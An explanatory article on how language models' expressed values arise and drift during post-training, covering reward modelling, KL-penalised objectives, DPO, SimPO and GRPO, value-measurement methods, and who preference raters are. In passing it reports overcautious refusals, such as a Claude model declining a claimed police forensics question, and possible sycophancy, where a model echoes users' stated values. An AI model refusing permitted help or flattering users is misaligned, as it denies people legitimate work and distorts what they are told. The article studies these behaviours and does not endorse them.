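# How values taught through human feedback and examples drift during AI training

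## How a language model is trained on human judgements

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one token at a time, what comes next (a token is a word or a piece of one). Developers first train the model on a vast amount of general text, a phase called pretraining. In a second phase, called post-training, they turn it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Much of post-training relies on human judgement. People write example answers for the model to reproduce, and they compare answers and mark the better one.

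This material shapes the model's tone and format, and also how it responds to questions that facts alone can't settle. Researchers who speak of a model's "values" usually mean the positions it expresses in those responses. The term doesn't imply that the model holds convictions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "What is the current immigration rate?", which asks for a fact, with "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", which asks for a judgement. If a model mostly replies to the second question by defending immigration, it expresses a pro-immigration value.

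Values in this sense can change during training, and they can differ from the values of the people who gave the feedback. Following the immigration question through the stages in order shows where each can happen.

### From general text to example answers

During pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token actually comes next in the text. The result is a base model, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer a user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how a base model and a post-trained model responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, correctly continued with George W. Bush but then moved on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. The post-trained model,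 Tülu 3 405B, replied in two sentences with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

A base model might follow the immigration question with more survey questions, or with an argument from an internet forum. Bhatia and colleagues had to add the word "Response:" after their prompts to get base models to reply at all. The replies can still favor one side, and at this stage any such bias comes from the pretraining text.

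Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to reproduce the answers by minimising −log π(y | x), where x is the prompt, y is the example answer and π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic description of the whole route, and describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from the base model GPT-3. Hired contractors wrote the answers in InstructGPT's SFT data, which covered about 13,000 prompts. Lambert still organises his edition of September 2026 around this recipe.

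Suppose one of the example answers is about immigration, and its writer set out the arguments on each side without taking a position. Training raises the probability of every token in that answer, given the question and the tokens before it. The loss doesn't distinguish the neutral stance from the paragraphing or the polite opening, so the model learns them together. The example also doesn't show what would be wrong with a different answer. Lambert makes this point in comparing SFT, which works token by token towards one specific text, with preference training, which works on whole responses and includes negative feedback.

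For the rest of the example, say that the model after SFT gives a neutral answer to the immigration question 90% of the time and defends immigration the other 10%. (These figures are invented.)

### Comparisons and the reward model

To go beyond imitation, developers collect preference data, in which each prompt has two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, selected with a screening test, to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts, and most of the answers came from the SFT model.

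A rater who gets the immigration question might see answer A, which defends immigration, next to answer B, which stays neutral. If the rater prefers A, the dataset records the prompt, with A as chosen and B as rejected, but not the reason. The rater may have preferred A because it expressed their own view or just because it was better written. Raters' choices also depend on their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data. Some "chosen" labels come from a model instead of a person. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) built some of their preference data by sampling five answers per prompt and using a scoring model to select the best and the worst.

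The next step is to train a reward model on these choices. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. Developers usually make one by taking an existing language model and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single value. The reward model therefore starts with whatever leanings that language model had. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that some of these leanings survive training on preference data.

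What connects scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It puts the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B at

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs in the data.

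Say that 100 raters compare A with B, and 70 choose A. The average loss is then lowest where σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.7. Solving for the difference gives the log of the odds:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

An even split gives a difference of 0, and a split of 90 to 10 gives about 2.2. The reward difference depends only on the odds, meaning the number of raters who choose one answer for each rater who chooses the other. It does not reflect why the raters split. Seventy people who firmly prefer one answer and thirty who firmly prefer the other produce the same 0.85 as a hundred people who each waver and have a 70% chance of choosing the first.

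Only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt matter. Adding a constant to all of those scores doesn't change the predicted choices, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that it doesn't change the model that preference training aims to produce either. So a reward of 3 for defending immigration can be interpreted only by comparing it with the reward for the neutral answer.

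In practice, reward models predict raters' choices only roughly. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters in the training groups and 69.6% of the choices of the raters left out. The raters agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

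### The objective of preference training

Preference training then changes the language model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. The reward model replaces the human raters at this stage. Ouyang and colleagues used roughly 31,000 prompts for this training, none of which had human labels.

Pushing for reward alone goes wrong, for two reasons that Rafailov and colleagues give. A reward model is accurate only for answers that resemble the ones it was trained on, and a model that chases the score without restraint can collapse into giving one high-scoring answer over and over. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model, usually the one that SFT produced, and penalise departures from it. With π for the model in training and π_ref for this reference model, the objective is to maximise

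E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over answers drawn from π. The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

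This problem has an exact solution, which was known well before language models:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one.

Back to immigration. The reference model defends it in 10% of its answers. Suppose that every answer of this kind scores exactly 1 higher than every neutral answer, which by Bradley–Terry corresponds to raters splitting about 73 to 27. Let p be the share of supportive answers after training. Up to a constant, the objective is p minus β times the KL divergence between the shares (p, 1 − p) and (0.1, 0.9). Setting the derivative to zero gives

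ln[p/(1 − p)] = ln(0.1/0.9) + 1/β,

so training multiplies the odds of a supportive answer, which start at 1 to 9, by exp(1/β).

| β | Factor on the odds, exp(1/β) | New odds of support | New share of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.30 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.82 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2,447 | over 99.9% |

Depending on β, the same raters and the same reward model can therefore leave support for immigration as a minority answer or make it practically the only one. A model that always defended immigration would earn a reward of 1 and have a KL divergence of ln 10, about 2.3. At β = 1, subtracting the penalty leaves a score of −1.3, which is worse than the 0.1 the model gets by not changing at all. The best compromise is to defend immigration 23% of the time, which scores 0.16. At β = 0.1, the penalty for always defending it falls to 0.23, which leaves a score of 0.77.

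Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that this solution is logarithmic pooling, a known way of merging opinions. The trained model is a weighted geometric average of two distributions, one from the reference model with weight 1 and one from the rewards with weight 1/β. At β = 0.1, the rewards count ten times as much as the reference model, but the reference model still affects the result. If only one in 10,000 of its answers had defended immigration, the same reward at β = 0.1 would have raised that share to about 69%. An answer that the reference model never gives stays at zero probability whatever its score.

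The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward does the same as halving β. Papers also differ in how they use β. Christian and colleagues write the factor as exp(β · r) and the penalty weight as 1/β, so a β of 10 in their notation is 0.1 in the notation above. Bhatia and colleagues use the standard formulas, but when discussing one algorithm, DPO, they say that a *smaller* β keeps the model nearer to the reference. This contradicts both the solution and their own account of PPO.

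Training would also reach this solution only if it fully optimized its objective. An actual run takes a limited number of small steps and may stop well short.

### PPO, DPO, SimPO and GRPO

Four algorithms account for most of the experiments on how preference training affects values, and they stand in different relations to the penalised objective.

Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the model writes answers and the reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts the KL penalty token by token, and each update makes the better-scoring answers somewhat more likely.

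Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution to express the reward through the language model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the Z(x) term cancels. Developers can then compute the loss directly from the chosen and rejected answers in the dataset, without sampling during training.

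DPO raises the probability of a chosen answer *relative to the reference model*, which doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer ends up more likely than the rejected one. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO, the chosen answer had the higher average log probability per token in only about half of their training pairs. In the β = 1 row of the table, for example, the probability of support more than doubles, but support is still the less likely answer.

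Meng and colleagues proposed simple preference optimisation (SimPO) as a remedy. It drops the reference model and the KL penalty, uses the average log probability per token as the reward, and trains the model to give the chosen answer a higher reward than the rejected one by a set margin, γ. The formula does contain a β, typically between 2.0 and 2.5, but it only scales the reward difference and can't be compared with the other β values. Even without the penalty, Meng and colleagues measured a low KL divergence from the starting model, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of language models.

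Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards each one by how far it scores above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation, with a KL penalty in the loss. The reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made it widely known. GRPO doesn't need the extra network that PPO uses to estimate how well an answer is likely to score. It also changes what training aims for, since Vojnovic and Yun found that its solution isn't proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). In a group of two, for instance, the better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1 however small the difference between their rewards. If the reward model has learned that raters split 55 to 45 on immigration, GRPO favours the majority's answer in such a pair as strongly as if nearly all the raters had agreed.

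Many developers now leave the penalty out of GRPO. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) omits it "for simplicity and memory saving", and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it when training a model on mathematics, where a fixed rule checks whether each answer is correct. Lambert lists this kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as the newest part of post-training, alongside SFT and preference training. No rule can check an answer to the immigration question, but training on mathematics could still shift that answer because it updates the same parameters, and without a penalty no term in the objective limits that shift.

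### Transmission gap and value drift

The transmission gap is the difference, at a single point in time, between the values a model has absorbed and those of the people who gave the feedback. Because those people are a particular group, a model can match their values closely and still be far from what most of its users think. Ouyang and colleagues said that their procedure fitted GPT-3 to the stated preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers", and they did not claim to have captured human values in general.

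Value drift is a change in a model's values, either between two points in its own training or between it and another model trained from it. Measuring drift means comparing the values before and after, which takes some care but requires no information about the raters.

The invented immigration numbers show that the size of a model's drift doesn't determine how far it ends up from its raters. The raters' 73% is a crude stand-in for what they value. After SFT the model defends immigration 10% of the time, so the gap is 63 percentage points before any drift. Preference training at β = 1 raises the model's rate to 23%, a drift of 13 points that narrows the gap to 50. At β = 0.1 the drift is about 90 points, and the model overshoots its raters by 27. Both drifts bring this model closer to its raters, but drift can also move a model further away.

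On this question, a β of about 0.31 would give the raters' 73%. On a question where the reference model starts at 50% and the raters split the same way, β would have to be 1. Developers set a single β for the whole run, so even training that reached the exact solution would match the raters on some questions but not on others.

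## How a model's values and their drift are measured

The immigration example has so far used invented shares of supportive and neutral answers. To measure real shares, researchers pick questions, collect the model's answers and decide which value each answer expresses. Their methods are quite different, and the choice of method affects what counts as drift.

### Stances on contested topics

Bhatia and colleagues built their test from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts that people from 75 countries wrote for language models. They used GPT-4o to rephrase the prompts as questions, clustered these by meaning, and kept 11 topics on which people's values clearly differ, such as abortion, the death penalty and immigration. They then removed questions that didn't call for a value judgement and drew 50 at random from each topic, or 550 in all.

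Bhatia and colleagues have the model under test answer each question five times. GPT-4o then labels each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral, with a probability for each label, so a single answer might count as 0.8 support and 0.2 neutral. They average these probabilities over the five answers and then over the 50 questions to get the model's value on the topic, v, a set of three numbers that sum to one.

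*Drift magnitude* is the change in one of these numbers between two checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training):

M(support) = v(support, end) − v(support, start).

*Drift time* is the fraction of training steps that pass before the number comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point in the run.

Suppose that the model from the earlier example goes through 1,000 steps of preference training at β = 1, with these (again invented) results on immigration:

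| Step | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.00 |

The drift magnitude is 0.13 for support and −0.13 for neutral. Support peaks at 0.25. If the confidence interval around that peak runs from 0.21 to 0.29, support first enters that range at step 200, and the drift time is 0.2. Because the magnitude compares only the endpoints, it would have been zero if support had climbed to 0.25 and then fallen back to its starting value of 0.10. The topic average can also hide opposite shifts on individual questions.

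"Neutral" is the least clear of the three labels. GPT-4o is instructed to apply it both to answers that take neither side and to answers that avoid the subject, so a careful account of both positions on immigration gets the same label as a refusal to discuss it. A model could therefore switch entirely from one kind of answer to the other without any measured drift. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral examples from WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations that they used for SFT, and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions.

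### Agreement with survey groups

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures whose opinions a model's answers resemble, which a stance distribution doesn't show. It uses OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. The researchers compare two groups of respondents at a time that differ in party, education or religion, and treat each group's majority answer as its opinion. They keep only the questions on which the two majority answers differ, which leaves 200 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

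If n₁ of the model's answers match the first group and n₂ match the second, the agreement score is

Agr = n₁/(n₁ + n₂).

If 90 answers match the first group and 10 match the second, agreement is 0.9. A score of 0.5 means the model matches both groups equally often. The score excludes answers that match neither group, so a model with those 90 and 10 matches would still score 0.9 if its answers to the other 100 of the 200 party questions matched neither.

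The amplification score compares agreement with p, the share of training examples that gave the first group's answer:

Amp = Agr − p if p > 0.5, and Amp = p − Agr if p < 0.5.

If 70% of the training data reflected the first group's view, an agreement of 0.9 means an amplification of 0.2, out of a possible 0.3. A model that scores 0.7 after training on that data has zero amplification, but it isn't even-handed, because it still sides with the first group on most of the questions that divide the two.

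Amplification could also be an artefact of recording only the model's most likely answer. If a model gives the first group's answer a probability of 70% on every question, its most likely answer always matches that group. Agreement is then 1.0, even though the model's probabilities reproduce the training mixture exactly. Liu and colleagues checked for this by computing agreement from the full answer probabilities and found the same patterns.

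### Values in real conversations

Both of these tests use questions that researchers selected. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) instead studied real conversations with Claude, the assistant made by their employer, Anthropic. They sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's responses relied more on interpretation than on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read these conversations and listed the values in Claude's responses as short labels.

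Huang and colleagues define a value as a normative consideration that guides how a model reasons about or settles on a response. A value can be implicit. For example, if a user complains that their job doesn't suit them, advice to reshape the role expresses "personal agency", and advice to use it to learn new skills expresses "professional growth". Their method produced 3,307 different values. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, while three quarters of the values each occurred less than 0.04% of the time.

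Which values appear depends heavily on the task, so Huang and colleagues also compare the observed count O of a value in each kind of task with the count E that would be expected if value and task were unrelated:

r = (O − E)/√[E(1 − p_value)(1 − p_task)],

where p_value and p_task are the value's and the task's shares of all the observations. Say that "healthy boundaries" makes up 1% of 10,000 observations and relationship advice makes up 5%. The expected overlap is 5. If the actual overlap is 30, r is about 11.5, far above the 4.33 that Huang and colleagues require for significance.

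This task dependence makes the method awkward for measuring drift. "Healthy boundaries" might become more common from one model to the next just because more people asked for relationship advice. The method also needs a deployed model with many users, so it can't be used to follow an experimental model through training. Some of the values may also come from the users. In 20.1% of the supportive exchanges in which the user had stated a value, Claude expressed the same one. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

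### Rankings from conflicts between values

Frequencies don't show which of two values a model favors when a response can't fully serve both. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, drew 150,000 random pairs of values from Huang and colleagues' list and had language models write user requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. In one request, where "task adherence" conflicts with "business optimization", the user asks for a paragraph telling a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs.

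Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus wrote a rubric for each request, describing responses from 0 (extremely opposed to the value) to 6 (extremely in favour of it), and a model scored the twelve answers on this scale for both values. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the requests where the twelve scores for at least one value had a standard deviation of 1.5 or more. After they removed near-duplicates, 43,960 requests remained.

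They were looking for gaps and contradictions in the written principles that developers train models on, so they didn't rank the values. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* turns their data into a ranking by grouping the labels into 265 broader values and treating each request as a match between two values. If an answer scores 5 for one value and 2 for the other, the first value wins. The Bradley–Terry model then turns the wins and losses into a score for each value, just as it turns raters' choices into rewards.

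Researchers can measure drift by repeating the test at each stage of training and comparing these scores. The scores are relative, so a value can rise in the ranking only if another falls. Because the test uses requests on which leading models disagreed, the ranking describes contentious cases better than everyday use.

### How refusals distort the rankings

Tim Hua and colleagues (2026) ranked the roughly 3,300 individual values in the same data in *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*. In one problematic example, a user who claimed to be helping the police investigate a suspected child predator asked how investigators recover deleted files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance. The grader gave this response 2 out of 6 for "legal justice" and 0 for "experience sharing", so the ranking counted it as a win for legal justice even though Claude had refused to help with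 what the user described as a police investigation.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* measures how closely value scores track refusals. For each value, it calculates the fraction of the rubric's level 6 example responses that are refusals. This refusal score is high for a value like "intellectual property rights", which the rubrics often illustrate with refusals. In many of the twelve models, the refusal scores correlate strongly with the value scores. The correlation is positive for the Claude models and negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. How readily a model refuses can therefore explain much of its ranking of 265 values.

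Hua and colleagues report that Claude's and Grok's rankings are negatively correlated. This may mostly be because Claude refuses more, rather than because the two models disagree deeply about values.

The revised test in *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* uses requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't refuse and rubrics that contain no refusals. Value scores on this test still correlate with refusal scores from the old one. The explanation offered is that a model that strongly expresses one value that often calls for refusal usually expresses other such values strongly too, even when refusal isn't an option. So the revised test removes refusals but not the general cautiousness behind them. An earlier summary of the project from MATS, the research programme that hosted it, attributed most of the value change during one model's DPO training to the model becoming less likely to refuse.

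### Sensitivity to format and wording

Survey questions have a different weakness, which is that a model's answers can depend on how the options are presented. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number, neither of which affects the meaning of a question. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answers often shifted by more than 0.114, which is the standard deviation between countries in the human data. A researcher could easily mistake such a shift for a cultural difference.

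The results of indirect questions also depended on how the questions were asked. Khan and colleagues had models rate pairs of job application letters that conveyed different cultural values, such as individualism or collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions, and changing the number of points on the rating scale did so on five.

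Liu and colleagues' multiple-choice test is the most exposed to this problem. They compare models under the same format, which removes any effect that is the same for all of them, but not differences that arise when training changes how a model reacts to the format. Bhatia and colleagues avoid answer options by collecting free text. But their five answers all come from one wording of the question, so they show how much answers vary between samples, not how much they vary when the question is rephrased.

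Results on a few topics may not extend to others. Khan and colleagues found that grouping countries by only one or two cultural dimensions barely did better than chance at recovering the groups that all six produced, both in human data and for models answering on behalf of those countries. A shift on immigration may therefore be a poor guide to shifts on untested topics.

### Models as judges

All of these instruments except the multiple-choice test use a language model to classify what an answer expresses. Two of the researchers who developed the stance test checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92. With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between about 85% and 96%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o on 93.4% of 25,000 answers, so the results probably don't depend on the choice of GPT-4o, though both models could mislabel the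 same answers.

When measuring drift, a constant error matters less than one that depends on style. If GPT-4o always overstated support by five points, the error would cancel out when comparing two checkpoints. But training changes style too, so a judge that scored warmth as support would report drift in a model that had only become friendlier.

Human reviewers in Huang and colleagues' study accepted the extracted values 98.8% of the time, an even higher figure. However, a label such as "helpfulness" fits almost any cooperative answer, so reviewers could accept it without agreeing that it was the most important value. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness in its own responses.

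Judges agree less often when the judgement is harder. Zhang and colleagues had three models decide whether each of 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and any two of them agreed only 68% to 77% of the time. One response gave a homeschooling parent the science curriculum they had requested, without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted it because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected to the omissions. The judges disagreed about values in this case, so the correct label depends on which judge one trusts.

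### Do models have coherent preferences?

These difficulties contribute to a dispute about whether models have stable values to measure. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that they do. They have models choose between pairs of outcomes and test whether the choices fit a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that the model picks the outcome with the higher number. No such function exists for a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They report that the choices fit a utility function better as models become more capable, and conclude that value systems emerge in models without developers programming them.

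In an earlier study, GPT-4o appeared to value lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. Khan and colleagues repeated this comparison for the same 11 countries with two response scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option for every pair of countries.

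I think this is strong evidence against saying that GPT-4o simply values lives unequally.

It is weaker evidence against coherence, because a model that values all lives equally is coherent. One utility function could produce both results if it contained tiny differences that matter only when the model has to choose, but the forced choice would then greatly exaggerate those differences.

Coherence also seems to vary a lot between models. Hua and colleagues fitted their rankings on 90% of the requests and predicted which value would win in the remaining 10%. Accuracy was 88.1% for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.6% for o3 and 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing. A single fixed ranking therefore explains little of what the last two models do. Even the high figures may partly reflect models consistently refusing or complying. Tang, Pan and colleagues, in *Probing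 the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, tested how different prompting strategies affect value rankings and concluded that the rankings aren't stable.

### From expressed values to behaviour

An expressed value is a tendency to give a certain kind of answer to a certain kind of question. Researchers have to test separately whether it predicts behaviour elsewhere. Hua and colleagues did so with Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one model holds long conversations with another and grades its conduct. They tested four models on 20 pairs of values, choosing pairs for which the rankings predicted strong preferences. In the conversations, the models favoured the higher-ranked value more often than chance would predict. The rankings predicted behaviour least well for GPT-4.1-mini, which also had the weakest preferences between the tested values.

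The rankings didn't help to predict refusals in a second experiment. Hua and colleagues wrote borderline requests that a model might reject and rephrased them to appeal to values the model ranked highly. If those values governed the decision, the model should have complied more often. None of the four models did, except Grok-4 on one set of requests, a result they say could be noise. They suggest that current training instils something like hard rules about refusing, which override the model's other values.

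## What raters' choices record, and whose judgements they are

The transmission gap compares a model with the people who gave the feedback. Those people are usually a hired group working from written instructions, and they choose among answers that somebody else supplied. Their choices reflect these arrangements as well as their own values.

### Who the raters are and how often they agree

Ouyang and colleagues found their contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates scored higher on the screening test if they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were best, so the test favoured people who already judged much as the researchers did. Nineteen contractors later answered a voluntary survey. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a degree. The largest nationalities were Filipino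 and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

The instruction to put helpfulness first applied only to the training data. For the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues asked the contractors to rank truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness, because these were what they "really care about". A contractor could therefore prefer a detailed answer to a dangerous request in one phase and reject it in the other without changing their mind. The contractors also judged responses to prompts that other people had written, and had to guess what those people wanted.

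The screening doesn't explain why these contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, since a second group from the same vendors, which never took the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Neither figure shows how disagreement was spread across pairs. Leaving ties aside, raters would agree 72.6% of the time if they split about 84 to 16 on every pair, or if they were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. In the second case, more than half the labels would depend entirely on who received the pair.

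Researchers can't distinguish these cases in most preference datasets, because only one person rates each prompt. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compare their dataset, Community Alignment, with PRISM and with HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness that developers still use widely.

| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Raters per prompt |
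|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 169,352 | 1 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

Raters from different groups don't always choose differently. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people responded to each everyday scenario by choosing between courses of action. People chose the action that expressed a given trait about equally often across the nationalities, ages and genders in the sample. But most participants lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and groups with equal averages can still disagree about individual scenarios.

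### What people disagree about

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to record disagreement instead of averaging it away in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, from which Bhatia and colleagues drew their questions. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each participant filled in a survey and was asked to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something connected to their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

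Survey participants largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter, giving them average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. They gave an average rating of 54 to the importance of a model reflecting their own values, with a standard deviation of 26. So people disagreed both about values and about whether a model should share theirs.

PRISM is broader than the InstructGPT data but isn't representative of humanity. All the participants spoke English, and the group was disproportionately white, Western and educated. Kirk and colleagues included samples matched to census data for the United Kingdom and the United States, which improved coverage within those countries but tilted the whole dataset towards them.

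Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey nationally representative samples, totalling 15,000 people, in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to "secular-rational" ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. For each everyday request, participants chose among four answers: two leaning towards opposite ends of a dimension, a balanced one, and the default answer of Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B.

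In every country, people's average positions clustered around the balanced answer, with a substantial share of people in each of the four quadrants. Much of the disagreement was therefore between people in the same country. A developer who recruited raters from more countries, but from only one social group in each, could miss it.

### Answers too alike to choose between

Recruiting varied raters achieves little if they all see similar answers. Suppose a rater who opposes immigration gets one answer that defends it and one that stays neutral. They will probably choose the neutral one, and the dataset will record a preference for neutrality that this rater doesn't have.

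Developers usually produce the candidate answers by sampling repeatedly from one model or several. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a set of four such answers contained at least one that leaned towards a given value. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets had an answer expressing traditional values, and 30% had one expressing survival values. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, didn't reliably help because it varies the wording more than the values.

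They then tested whether models could learn a preference from such data. GPT-4o labelled pairs of answers to PRISM prompts, always choosing the one closer to a given value, such as traditional values. Models trained on these labels with SFT, DPO or GRPO barely changed, winning comparisons with the original model about as often as expected by chance. This was true even with PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models. Because GPT-4o applied a single standard throughout, disagreement or carelessness among raters can't explain the failure.

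Zhang and colleagues fixed this by asking one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, and the trained models' win rates rose to around 70–90%. GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, so the absolute win rates may be too high, but it also judged the failed runs. Community Alignment uses the same method.

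### What audits find in preference data

Two audits have tried to describe the values in existing datasets. For *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) first searched philosophy and technology-studies journals for work on human values and grouped what they found into seven categories, including "wisdom and knowledge", "duty and accountability" and "justice and human/animal rights". Five researchers then labelled 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF. A language model trained on these labels classified all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets: WebGPT Comparisons, which OpenAI collected for a model that answers questions using web searches, and Alpaca GPT-4, a set of instructions with answers by GPT-4. The table shows the two most common categories and the rarest one.

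| Category | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets favour knowledge and usefulness over civic and moral values, and that a model can't learn the full range of considerations about justice from so few examples. The second conclusion is plausible, but the shares reflect what people ask more than what raters prefer. A request for the nearest place to get a flu vaccination counts as "information seeking" whichever answer raters choose. For WebGPT, the researchers classified the first answer in each pair whether or not raters had chosen it, and the version of Alpaca GPT-4 they used contains no raters' choices.

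The near-identical columns for HH-RLHF fit other evidence that the value gap in common datasets is small. But the chosen and rejected versions of a conversation differ only in the last reply, and the classifier processed at most 128 tokens, so in long conversations it may never have reached that reply.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, avoid both problems by working with the difference between the two answers, and they don't decide in advance which values to look for. Their method has three steps:

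1. They turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, learns to describe these differences. It has 32 features for each dataset, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in words, for example "uses emojis". Movva and colleagues keep a description only if it predicts the feature on other pairs.
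3. They estimate how each feature z relates to the raters' choices, using P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ), where ℓ is the difference in length. Without ℓ, a feature could look popular only because longer answers have more of it.

The first two steps, which need no labels, show which preferences a dataset could measure, and the third shows which ones the raters expressed. In predicting choices, the features achieve only 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance. They overlap with the reasons people give. In a sample from Community Alignment, 60.4% of raters' written explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly selected inactive features.

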